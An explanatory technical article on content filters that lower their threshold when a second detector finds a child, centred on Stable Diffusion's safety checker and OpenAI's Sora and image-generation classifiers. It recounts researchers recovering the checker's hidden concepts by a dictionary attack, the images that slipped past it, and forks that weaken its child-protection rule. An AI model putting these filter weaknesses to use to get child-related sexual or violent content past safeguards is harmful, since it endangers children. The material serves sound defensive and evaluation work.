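# Lowering a content filter's threshold when a second detector fires: how special-care rules work and what they cost

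## What a conditional threshold is

A content filter is software that determines whether a platform or an AI product may show a piece of text, an image or a video. Most filters use a trained model, called the base classifier, to score each item for some kind of harm, and they block the item when its score passes a fixed limit, the threshold. A conditional threshold drops when a second model, the trigger detector, finds a sensitive subject in the same item, most often a child, so the filter blocks at a lower score than usual.

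The best-documented case is the safety checker that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from its code that three "special care concepts", all descriptions of children, make the checker stricter. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes "much stricter thresholds" for sexual, violent and self-harm content whenever a text request to the company's video generator involves someone under 18. The *Sora 2 System Card* also describes stringent thresholds for minors in the successor model, though the Sora product has been unavailable since April 2026.

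### From a score to a decision

A classifier takes in an image or text and returns a number. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and a higher number means more confidence that the item belongs in the category. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

Scores from different classifiers don't share a scale, so a score is hard to interpret without its threshold. Stable Diffusion's checker measures how closely a numerical representation of the image matches that of a word such as "nude", and it blocks the image if the similarity for that word is above 0.19. A threshold can also become outdated. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules built on its scores when it upgrades the model.

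Confidence is also different from severity. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would call the second worse. The Gemini filter blocks content based on that probability. So a filter that lowers its threshold for pictures of children is acting on weaker evidence. Whether it also catches milder material depends on how the base classifier scores that material.

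The threshold turns a classifier's score into a decision. Google's beginner lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam classifier scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

A stricter filter has a lower threshold, and the vocabulary is confusing enough to cause mistakes. Gemini's strictest setting, "Block most", blocks anything with even a low probability of harm, while "Block few" blocks only content with a high probability. But OpenAI wrote of "heightened thresholds" on Sora's public Explore page when it meant tighter filtering. According to a comment in Stable Diffusion's checker code, quoted by Boykis (2022), increasing an adjustment value makes the filter stronger. Raising this value makes the checker more likely to block an image, just as lowering the threshold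 would.

### Two kinds of error

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Lowering the threshold generally reduces false negatives and adds false positives. The table below gives invented counts for one classifier on 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.50 |
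|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 80 | 92 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 99 | 396 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,801 | 9,504 |
| Recall | 80% | 92% |
| Precision | 45% | 19% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80 of 100 at the higher threshold. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, here 80 of 179. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 catches 12 more harmful images but blocks 297 more harmless ones, or about 25 for each extra catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the harmful images are. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, as Google points out, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate when only 1% of the items are positive.

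That 1% is the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic, and precision depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the 0.70 threshold would catch 800 of them and wrongly block 90 other images, so precision would be 90%. Real base rates tend to be below 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.08%, the invented classifier would have a precision of about 6%. Meta's figure covers only what remains after moderation, so the rate among raw uploads is presumably higher.

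Meta nevertheless reports that about 91% of its removals on Facebook, across all policies, are correct. A system can reach that level only if it very rarely blocks harmless items. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), wrong removals were less than 0.1% of everything users produced, compared with roughly 1% in the invented example.

When a conditional threshold is lowered, its precision depends on the base rate among items on which the trigger detector fires. That rate can be quite different from the rate in all traffic, so a designer who knows only the overall rate can't say what the precision will be.

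### Why the subject of an item should matter

A filter with a single threshold makes the same trade-off between missing harmful items and blocking acceptable ones, whatever the subject. The case for a conditional threshold is that some subjects call for a different trade-off, because a subject and an attribute can each be acceptable alone but harmful together. Many services allow photographs of children, and some allow adult nudity. Very few people would want a filter to allow a borderline sexual image of a child as readily as a borderline image of an adult.

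Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives this example as a reason for checking captions and images jointly: the request "image of a pig" is harmless, and so is a photograph of a person from a marginalised group, but the pair is a degrading representation. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tests 167 pairs of an image and a question that are harmful only in combination. It replaces the image, the question, or both with harmless ones, which gives four conditions, and only the original pairing is harmful. The analysis can then separate the effects of the image alone and the question alone from their interaction, which a filter misses when it checks each separately.

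Ordinary moderation tools do poorly on such cases. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, built sets of images that are innocuous one by one, for example scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest a suicide by overdose. OpenAI's moderation model caught about 16% of the 287 harmful sets in their test when they joined each set into a single picture. Its category for sexual content involving minors has a more basic gap: it covers text only, and an image sent without text always scores 0. (OpenAI has a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material, open to approved organisations.)

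A conditional threshold helps only when the base classifier's score is already raised but still below the usual threshold. The result of Lv and colleagues is therefore not straightforward support for conditional thresholds. If the three pictures together score 0.02 for self-harm, no sensible reduction in the threshold will catch them, and the filter needs a model that can interpret the pictures in combination.

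Medicine has long used conditional thresholds too. CDC's *Tuberculin Skin Testing* (2020), a fact sheet from the US public health agency, gives the size at which a swelling on the forearm counts as a positive test for tuberculosis. The threshold is 15 millimetres for people with no known risk factors, 10 for groups such as laboratory workers and children under five, and 5 for people with HIV or a recent contact with an infectious patient. The YEARS algorithm for suspected blood clots in the lung is even more like the filters because it has only two thresholds. According to *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms*, doctors order a scan when D-dimer, a blood marker, reaches 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, or 500 if the patient shows at least one of three clinical signs.

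The tuberculosis fact sheet bases its cut-offs on how likely the person is to be infected and how likely an infection is to progress to disease. Similar reasons can justify a content filter's thresholds, but the balance seems different. Most pictures of children are harmless, so the presence of a child does little to raise the probability that an image breaks the rules, but it makes missing a violation more harmful.

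### The rule as a formula

Let *s* be the base classifier's score for an item, *t* the base threshold, and *d* the offset, meaning the amount by which the filter lowers the threshold. Let *g* equal 1 if the trigger detector fired and 0 if it did not. The filter then follows a single line:

**block if *s* > *t* − *d* · *g***

With a base threshold of 0.70 and an offset of 0.20, the filter blocks an item without a child if it scores above 0.70, and an item with a child if it scores above 0.50. The trigger detector changes the outcome only for scores between these two thresholds, a range called the threshold band. An image that scores 0.90 is blocked and one that scores 0.10 passes, whether or not the detector fires.

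A conditional threshold limits the damage from the trigger detector's mistakes. If the detector mistakes a young-looking adult for a child, the filter's decision changes only if the image's score falls in the band between the lowered and base thresholds. If it misses a child, the base threshold still applies, so the filter does no worse than it would without the rule. The rule can only add to the images that the base filter blocks.

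The value of *g* usually comes from a threshold too. The trigger detector produces its own score, *u*, and fires when *u* exceeds a cut-off *c*, so the designer has to choose *t*, *d* and *c*. The boundary between passed and blocked items is a step when *s* is plotted horizontally and *u* vertically. It runs straight up at *s* = 0.70 to the height *c*, turns left to *s* = 0.50, and then continues straight up. Everything to the right of this line is blocked. Awkwardly, two nearly identical images with base scores of 0.60 get opposite treatment if one has a trigger score just below *c* and the other just above it.

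### Other ways to combine two detectors

The simplest alternatives to a conditional threshold are to block if either detector fires and to block only if both do. Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*). A third option is a cascade, in which a fast first classifier decides which items a slower and more accurate one examines.

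Suppose a filter for violent images uses the thresholds above, with a child detector as the trigger. The cascade in this example doesn't use the child detector. It sends every image that scores above 0.40 for violence to a slower model, which looks at the whole picture and, we assume, always judges correctly. The results for four invented images are as follows.

| Image | Violence score | Child detected | Conditional threshold | Either fires | Both fire | Cascade |
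|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic battlefield scene, adults only | 0.85 | no | block | block | pass | block |
| Child blowing out birthday candles | 0.05 | yes | pass | block | pass | pass |
| Child with a bloodied face, adult with raised fist | 0.60 | yes | block | block | pass | block |
| Child in a vampire costume with fake blood | 0.60 | yes | block | block | pass | pass |

An "either fires" rule blocks a request when either detector fires, so it would block a birthday party scene just because a child is in it. Companies sometimes want this. In Sora, OpenAI rejected any request to animate an uploaded image that showed a person under 18, but it used a conditional threshold for text requests, with stricter limits when they involved minors.

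"Both fire" passes all four images because none combines a child with a score above 0.70. Lowering its violence threshold to 0.50 would block the injured child and the vampire but still pass the battlefield. Adding the ordinary filter back gives the conditional threshold, which blocks an image if *s* exceeds 0.70, or if *s* exceeds 0.50 and a child is present. If the offset is zero, the trigger detector has no effect, and if it is so large that every score exceeds the lowered threshold, the rule becomes "either fires".

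OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives counts that show how combining two detectors affects recall, although both of its detectors look for policy violations, one in the prompt and the other in the image. Of 685 images that broke the rules, the image check caught 598 and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, or 96%. A rule that required both to fire would have stopped only the 469 images, or 68%, that set off both. If the checks had missed images independently, about 20 would have escaped both, but 27 did, so the checks missed the same images somewhat more often than chance would predict. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the upper limit on false positives when either detector is enough to trigger the filter, which is the sum of the two separate false positive rates.

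A cascade is mainly a way to save computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a lightweight first layer rejected most candidates and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. *KidsNanny* (2026), a child-safety system, runs its first stage on every image in 11.7 milliseconds and runs the second only if the first classifies the image as unsafe or ambiguous, or if the image contains text. The final decision can still follow either of the simple rules. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes a "confirmation" policy, which rechecks flagged items and blocks only if both stages flag them, from a "screening" policy, which rechecks unflagged items and blocks if either stage flags them.

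The cascade in the table is a confirming one, and it is the only one of the four designs that blocks the image of the injured child and allows the image of the vampire. The conditional threshold treats both images the same way because their readings are identical, 0.60 and "child". The cascade has a weakness that Fanshawe and colleagues describe for medical tests. If the first test gives a false negative, the second is never done. If the image of the injured child had scored 0.35 for violence, the slower model would not have been run on that image.

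## How Stable Diffusion's safety checker applies the rule

The safety checker entered Stable Diffusion's code only days before the public could download the model. Patrick von Platen (2022), a developer of Hugging Face's image-generation library, diffusers, added it to the generation script in a patch he wrote on 19 August 2022. The checker's weights (its stored numbers) arrived a day later in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), the model repository of the research group behind Stable Diffusion, according to the repository's file history. Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August. Researchers with early access that month had no filter until three days before the public release, according to Rando and colleagues.

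The checker examines only the finished image and does not use the user's prompt. In the version of the script merged by Patrick Esser, one of the model's creators, the model decodes an image, and the script passes it to the checker and saves whatever the checker returns.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption have arrows that point in similar directions. The arrow for a photograph of a dog should therefore be closer in direction to the arrow for "a dog" than to the arrow for "a tractor".

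Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows *a* and *b* agree in direction:

**cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)**

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A picture and a phrase rarely score near 1 even when they match well, so the checker's thresholds can be as low as 0.2. A threshold of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, and lowering it to 0.18 widens the angle by roughly half a degree.

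A developer picks a phrase, runs it once through the text encoder, stores the result and chooses a threshold by hand. This design doesn't need a classifier trained on explicit pictures.

### The stored concepts

The checker stores 20 text embeddings. Seventeen describe sexual content and make up the base classifier. The other three, the special care concepts, make up the trigger detector. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases and reported the thresholds to two decimals. The right-hand column below shows the thresholds after subtracting the 0.01 offset.

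| Unsafe concepts | Base threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Nine concepts, among them "nude", "naked", "porn" and "explicit content" | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One anatomical term | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Five concepts, among them "sex", "18+" and "naked breast" | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| "naked child" | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The special care concepts have their own thresholds: 0.20 for "young girl", 0.22 for "young child" and 0.19 for "little girl". None is specific to boys, so to trigger the rule, a picture of a boy has to be close enough to "young child" or to one of the phrases about girls.

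"Naked child" is unusual among the 17 phrases because it names the combination that the special-care rule exists to catch. An image can match it directly, whether or not the trigger detector fires, so the checker covers this combination with both a compound phrase and a conditional threshold. The compound phrase has the highest threshold of the 17, but the highest threshold isn't necessarily the most lenient. Typical similarities vary by phrase, so 0.22 for one may be as strict as 0.19 for another.

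### What the code does with an image

The main version of the code goes through five steps:

1. It computes the image's embedding and the similarity of that embedding to all 20 stored ones.
2. It sets a variable called `adjustment` to 0.
3. For each special care concept, it takes the similarity, subtracts the threshold, adds `adjustment` and rounds to three decimals. If the result is above 0, the trigger has fired, and the code sets `adjustment` to 0.01.
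4. It repeats the calculation for the 17 unsafe concepts, with whatever value `adjustment` now has. One result above 0 is enough to mark the image as unsafe.
5. It replaces an unsafe image with zeros, which display as solid black, and returns the pictures with a yes-or-no flag for each. It also logs a warning that suggests trying "a different prompt and/or seed".

Apart from the rounding, this amounts to the formula for a conditional threshold with an offset of 0.01, applied to each unsafe concept *i* with its own score and base threshold:

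**block if *sᵢ* > *tᵢ* − 0.01 · *g* for any *i***

Suppose that an image's only notable scores are for "nude", with a base threshold of 0.19, and for "young child", which fires above 0.22. These invented scores show when the rule matters:

| "young child" | "nude" | Threshold for "nude" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.19 | passes |
| 0.215 | 0.185 | 0.19 | passes |
| 0.225 | 0.185 | 0.18 | blocked |
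| 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.18 | passes |

In the third row, the checker computes 0.225 − 0.22 = 0.005 for "young child", which fires the trigger. It then computes 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 for "nude" and blocks the image. Without the trigger, the second result would have been −0.005.

A log that a user uploaded to Hugging Face shows the checker's results for two images that passed. Their similarities to the unsafe concepts were between 0.023 and 0.098 below the thresholds. The special care rule could not have changed either outcome, since even the smallest gap was more than twice the offset. Two images are too few to draw conclusions about typical traffic.

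### Details that matter when reusing the code

The code sets `adjustment` to 0.01 and never adds to it, so an image that matches all three special care concepts gets the same lowered thresholds as an image that matches one. Once one special care concept has matched, the code also applies the 0.01 to those later in the list, so they match more easily. This changes the code's internal record of which concepts matched, but not the decision.

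Worse, overwriting the value can reverse the rule when a developer tunes the filter. According to the comment beside `adjustment`, raising its starting value makes the filter stronger. This works up to 0.01, although it shrinks the extra protection. With a starting value of 0.005, the threshold for "nude" is 0.185 ordinarily and 0.18 when the trigger fires. Above 0.01, the special-care rule makes the filter more lenient. With a starting value of 0.02, the threshold is 0.17 for an ordinary image, but when the trigger detector finds a child, the code resets the value to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 0.18. A developer who wants a stricter filter can avoid this by keeping the general adjustment and the special-care offset in separate variables and adding them together.

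Rounding effectively raises each stored threshold by about 0.0005, a twentieth of the offset. For example, a similarity of 0.1904 for "nude" exceeds the threshold by 0.0004, which rounds to 0, so the image passes.

A copy of the checker on Hugging Face includes a second version of the procedure for ONNX, a format for running models outside the software that trained them. In the ONNX version, the developers commented out both rounding steps, so it would block the image at 0.1904. The same comment about a stronger filter appears there, but `adjustment` enters only the calculation for the special care concepts, so raising it makes the trigger fire more often without changing the base thresholds. A team that tunes one version and deploys the other will get a different filter from the one it tested.

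The class also sets every threshold to a placeholder value of 1, which remains until a program loads the weights file. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a checker without its weights passes every image and raises no error. Testing the checker on a single image that it should block would reveal the problem.

Some of the names in the code are also misleading. The function called `cosine_distance` returns a similarity, so larger values mean a closer match, and the variables whose names end in `weights` hold thresholds. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation, refers to a "class probability", although the checker computes no probabilities, and doesn't mention the special care rule.

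Rando and colleagues describe the rule correctly in their paper's prose, but their pseudocode has three errors that make it an unreliable guide to the code. First, it swaps the two values of the adjustment, giving 0 when a special care concept matches and 0.01 when it doesn't, which would make the filter stricter for every image except those of children. Second, it assigns a value on every pass through the loop, so even with the numbers corrected, the result for the third concept would overwrite the results for the other two. The real code changes the value only on a match. Third, the pseudocode compares the special care scores with the thresholds of the unsafe concepts.

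While it runs, the checker records which special care concepts and which unsafe concepts matched, but it returns only the picture and the flag. An application therefore can't distinguish an image that failed the ordinary threshold from one that failed only because the trigger fired. Anyone who wants to measure how often the rule changes an outcome has to edit the code to keep the record of matches.

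### How researchers recovered the hidden concepts

The developers published the code and the 20 embeddings but not the phrases behind them. An embedding doesn't directly reveal its phrase, but anyone can encode a guess and compare the result with the embedding. Rando and colleagues treated this as a dictionary attack, in which an intruder recovers a weak password from its scrambled form by scrambling likely passwords until one matches.

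They first had to find out which version of CLIP the checker used. No documentation named it, but they found the answer in unmerged code changes. They then built a word list from the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of offensive words, names of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran each entry through CLIP's text encoder and compared the result with the stored embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1, which two texts can reach but a picture and a text can't, meant that they had found the phrase. For phrases of several words, they looked at the ten best single-word matches and guessed combinations, which gave them "explicit content" and "naked breast". Processing the list took around a minute on one rented graphics processor.

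The attack recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts and two of the three special care concepts exactly. The team's guesses for the rest were close, with similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. After the paper came out, someone pointed the researchers to a list of the concepts in plain text in a repository of LAION, the organisation whose image collection was used to train Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. "Naked person" should have been "naked child", and "small girl" should have been "little girl". A guess with a similarity of 0.93 had therefore missed the most important word in the list, which is a reason for caution with any reverse-engineered filter that has no such confirmation.

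LAION's list contains five special concepts, but the checker has only three. Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference. Nobody seems to have documented whether the developers dropped two concepts deliberately, for instance because they fired too often, or worked from another version of the list.

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the phrases. The documentation on Hugging Face says they did it "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had wanted to avoid exposing users to explicit terms. The researchers called this a valid point but thought the harm of secrecy outweighed it. A company building on Stable Diffusion could not know that the filter ignored violence, so it had no reason to add a filter of its own. Hidden lists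 can also conceal censorship. In the discussion natolambert opened on the documentation change, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, one user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity. The attack showed that it detected nothing else.

The researchers' argument seems stronger. The secrecy prevented reverse-engineering for only a few weeks before an easy, well-known method defeated it. A warning above the list would have been enough to spare users the explicit words.

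### What the checker missed and what it wrongly blocked

Rando and colleagues think stricter filtering for especially sensitive subjects is sensible but call this version of it "quite simplistic". They describe their tests as non-exhaustive, so their examples show that certain failures happen but provide little evidence of how often.

The checker's most obvious gap is violence. It let through every violent image tested, including images of violence against children. The special care rule doesn't help because it only lowers thresholds for sexual concepts. Even if a trigger detector recognises the child, the base classifier has no violence score to compare with a lower threshold.

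Crowded pictures are harder for the checker. CLIP produces a single embedding for the whole image, so every harmless object moves that embedding away from "nude". In one kind of busy scene, the filter missed explicit nudity about half the time. Rando and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the special care concepts would miss a child in a crowded picture for the same reason. If they are right, the rule fails where it would be most useful. Unrelated detail would lower the base classifier's score and also stop the trigger detector from firing. Even when the trigger did fire, it could offset a drop of only 0.01 in that score. They propose, among other remedies, checking parts of the image separately and adjusting CLIP so that explicit content weighs more heavily in its embeddings.

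The checker also blocks harmless pictures. When the team generated 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked eight. It blocked none when Trump was replaced with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". All the blocked examples in the paper exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", so CLIP appears to place pictures of Trump near that term for reasons unrelated to nudity. Boykis got a black square when generating dolphins for a blog post, and could only conclude that the picture was too close to one of the sexual terms.

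Two abstract images bear more directly on the special care rule. Both matched a special care concept and came close to "nude", although neither showed a child or a body. The trigger detector and the base classifier were therefore wrong about the same images. Both work from the same CLIP embedding, so an image that CLIP represents strangely can mislead them together. A designer using a shared embedding can't assume that base scores will be low when the trigger misfires, and should measure the scores in those cases or use a separate model for the trigger.

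*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a study of steering image generators away from inappropriate content, also found that the checker produced too many false positives to use for evaluation, but considered it suitable for warning users. The study and the checker disagree partly because they define inappropriate content differently. The study counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate and accepted other provocative images, while the checker's list includes "sexual" and "uncensored".

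### What ports and forks did with the rule

Developers have copied the checker into other software, sometimes changing the special care rule. The most faithful port is in Bumblebee, a library for running AI models in the programming language Elixir. It first tests the three special care concepts, which relate to children, then picks an adjustment of either 0.01 or 0 and applies it once to all 17 unsafe concepts. There is no rounding and no starting value to tune, so the overwriting problem can't occur. Bumblebee returns only a flag, and the application has to decide what to do with the picture. Bumblebee calls the three special care concepts "sensitive", while Rando and colleagues' paper uses that word for the 17 unsafe concepts.

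Many people who modify the checker want fewer false positives on pictures of adults. A modified copy of Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*, uploaded by the user kollof, shows how trying to reduce them can weaken the protection of children. It starts `adjustment` at −0.008, which raises the ordinary threshold for "nude" from 0.19 to 0.198. But the main code uses the same variable for the trigger, so "young child" now has to exceed 0.228 instead of 0.22. When the trigger does fire, the code resets `adjustment` to 0.01 and the "nude" threshold drops to 0.18, as in the original. The gap between the ordinary and lowered "nude" thresholds therefore widens from 0.01 to 0.018.

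This fork passes the image that the original checker blocked in the worked example, which scored 0.225 for "young child" and 0.185 for "nude". The trigger no longer fires, and the "nude" score is well below the threshold of 0.198. The ONNX version in the same file starts from −0.01, but it leaves the ordinary thresholds alone and only makes the trigger harder to set off. It therefore weakens the special care rule without reducing false positives on adults.

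A fork on Replicate, a service for running models online, has a separate setting that makes ordinary detection less strict without relaxing special care detection, according to littletry's description of *nsfw-filter-custom*. The description doesn't give the arithmetic. If images that fire the trigger keep their original lowered thresholds, relaxing the ordinary threshold for "nude" to 0.22 leaves the threshold for images of children at 0.18, so the gap between them is four times the original. That would be the right way to loosen such a filter, since the operator accepts more risk for adult content without accepting more for images of children.

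Mistakes can also occur in the code that calls the checker. Diffusers does not include the checker in the pipeline for SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, but a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* offers sample code for adding it manually. The sample converts the pictures to arrays, and the checker blacks out those it flags as unsafe. By default, however, the sample returns the original pictures along with the flags. A developer who uses this code and ignores the flags will show users the flagged pictures unaltered.

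### The checker in 2026

Diffusers is in active development. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements, lists a security release on 27 October 2026. Version 0.42.0, released four days earlier, included a fix to the Stable Diffusion tests, so the maintainers still do some work on the old pipeline. None of the changes listed for that version concerns the checker. The ONNX version is less likely to be maintained, because version 0.41.0 deprecated ONNX support on 6 October and directed users to a separate library.

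The official weights still use the concepts and thresholds of 2022, which do not cover violence. The file history at CompVis contains the original upload of August 2022 and a conversion to another file format in February 2023. The group's separate repository for the checker, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, has a similar history, with a model card added after the weights. A copy of that card, which zsxkib published with a hosted version of the checker in *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, still has "More information needed" for the developer, the language and the licence.

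(Hugging Face has deprecated a pipeline with a confusingly similar name. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents a different method, which steers the model away from unwanted content during generation and has a checker class of its own.)

It is hard to say how many services still run the checker. The two hosted versions on Replicate have had only about 1,300 and 576 runs, but the people most likely to use the checker run Stable Diffusion on their own machines, where runs aren't counted. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. Poppi (2025) includes it among the image classifiers in a study of safety in vision-language models. That paper's description of the checker covers the comparison with 17 predefined strings but not the three special care concepts.

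## Choosing the trigger and setting its own threshold

A conditional threshold can only help with items its trigger detector recognises, because the base threshold still applies to the rest. Suppose 1,000 harmful images of children score between the lowered threshold and the base threshold. The filter blocks 980 of them if the trigger's recall is 98%, but if recall is 60% it blocks only 600 and lets the other 400 through.

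The rule's effectiveness depends on the trigger's recall on those 1,000 images, which may be lower than its recall on a test set of clear portraits. Stable Diffusion's documentation gives neither figure for the special care concepts. OpenAI published test results for Sora's trigger, which makes Sora the most useful case for anyone designing such a rule.

### What the trigger should detect

A trigger can respond to a child in the picture, to a child in the text of a request, or to a young person using the service. The text and the picture don't always match. Almost any picture of "a school canteen at lunchtime" will contain several children, although the request mentions none, while "a letter to my daughter, lying on a desk" mentions a child who doesn't need to appear in the picture. The system can check the text before generating anything, and the text sometimes includes an explicit age,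 which is better evidence than a face.

A user's age concerns who will see the result, and platforms often have to estimate it from behaviour. A service that wants to protect young users and also restrict violent scenes with children needs two triggers, one based on the user and one based on the content. A 15-year-old who requests a bloody battle between adults should set off the first, and an adult who requests a violent scene with a child should set off the second.

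The designer also has to decide whether the trigger should fire on drawings of children. A photograph may show a real child whom the output could harm, which is a reason to treat photographs more strictly. But Sora's policy allowed cartoon and sketched children only in non-sexual images, and if the trigger ignores drawings, only the base threshold enforces that rule. Drawings are also harder to test on, because a drawn character has no true age and the label in a test set records the labeler's opinion.

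Many pictures show several people, and the rule usually needs a single answer. The classifier in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation in ChatGPT, returns "photorealistic child" for any picture that contains both a child and an adult. This is the cautious choice, but it has two costs. It lowers the threshold for the whole picture, so a beach photograph of adults in swimwear gets stricter treatment because a child is playing in the background. False alarms can also accumulate. If a detector checks each face separately, wrongly flags an adult with probability *f*, and makes its errors independently, it will flag a photograph of *n* adults with probability

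**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

With *f* at 2.6%, it flags 2.6% of portraits of one adult but about 23% of photographs of ten.

### Sora's rules for minors

Sora launched in December 2024 for users aged 18 and over, so its rules on minors applied to content rather than users. OpenAI built a classifier to predict whether an image showed someone under 18 or whether the accompanying text referred to a minor. It refused flagged image uploads but only applied stricter thresholds to flagged text requests.

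OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but its rules prohibited depicting real minors. An uploaded photograph probably shows a real child, whereas a text request usually describes an invented one.

The stricter thresholds applied to the finished video. Two classifiers, one for general moderation and one for child safety that OpenAI had built for its image generator DALL·E, examined two frames per second, or about 40 frames for the longest video Sora allowed. Because the trigger checked the text and these classifiers checked the images, the design avoids the weakness in Stable Diffusion's checker, where one unusual embedding can cause errors in both the trigger and the base check. However, a request that never mentions a child can still produce a video of one, and the trigger would miss it. Sora also filtered its output for minors, but the system card ties the stricter thresholds to the text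 and doesn't mention applying them when a child first appears in the video.

Sora also had a much simpler trigger, an uploaded image, which made its thresholds for nudity and suggestive content stricter. Testers had found that harmless uploads could be turned into prohibited videos. This trigger needs no classifier because the software can check directly whether the user uploaded a file. When such a fact tracks the risk well enough, it is a better trigger than a prediction.

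### What the Sora test measured

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. The correct label was "child" only for images of realistic children, because the policy was to reject those and allow images of fictional children.

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
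| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |

The classifier missed 34 images of realistic children, for a recall of 97.86%. Precision was 80.95%, because 366 of the 1,921 images it flagged were not of realistic children.

The card appears to swap two of its accuracy figures. It lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictional adults, but the counts work out to 97.37% for realistic adults (1,334 of 1,370) and 99.27% for fictional ones (958 of 965). This matters to a designer because the listed figure makes the classifier's error rate on photographs of adults look less than a third of what it was.

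Fictional children account for 323 of the 366 false alarms. Without the fictional children, precision would have been about 97%. The classifier was good at telling children from adults and much worse at telling photographs from drawings.

Those 323 are errors for a rule that refuses uploads of real children, but they are correct for a conditional threshold that should also protect against sexual drawings of children. Under that threshold, the 727 fictional children that the classifier did not flag count as errors instead. If "child" is the right answer for every depicted child, the same counts give a precision of 98% and a recall of only 71%. A team that reuses a trigger for a new rule has to recalculate precision and recall, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

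Precision also depends on the share of images that show children. In the test, more than half of the realistic images did. If 5% of uploaded photographs showed children and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the flagged photographs would be of adults.

A bigger limitation for judging a conditional threshold is that all 4,974 test items were images, and Sora's rule for images was refusal. The lowered thresholds depended on how the classifier read text, and OpenAI published no results for that. The figures are therefore good evidence about the refusal rule but almost no evidence of how often the lowered thresholds applied when they should have.

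### Tuning the trigger for caution

The classifier for 4o image generation, released in March 2025, was developed from Sora's. It sorted each upload into one of three classes: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. OpenAI tuned it to label borderline cases "child". The classifier was tested on nearly 4,000 images. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit uploaded photographs of children, although it could generate realistic images of children from text, subject to its other safety rules.

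| Class | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The tuning lowered adult recall. The classifier mislabelled about 206 of the 919 adults. It rarely failed to notice a person (recall for people of any age was 0.99), so it must have labelled most of those 206 as children. That is roughly one adult in five, compared with one in 38 in the Sora test. The tuning may not explain the whole increase, because the test sets differ and the later one may have contained more young-looking adults.

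The precision for children is nearly the same in the two tests, 0.80 and 0.81, but the mistakes are different. In Sora's test, 12% of the false alarms were adults, real or fictional. In the 4o test, around 190 of the roughly 270 false alarms must have been real adults. A designer who looked only at precision would not have seen that the later classifier's mistakes mostly inconvenienced real people.

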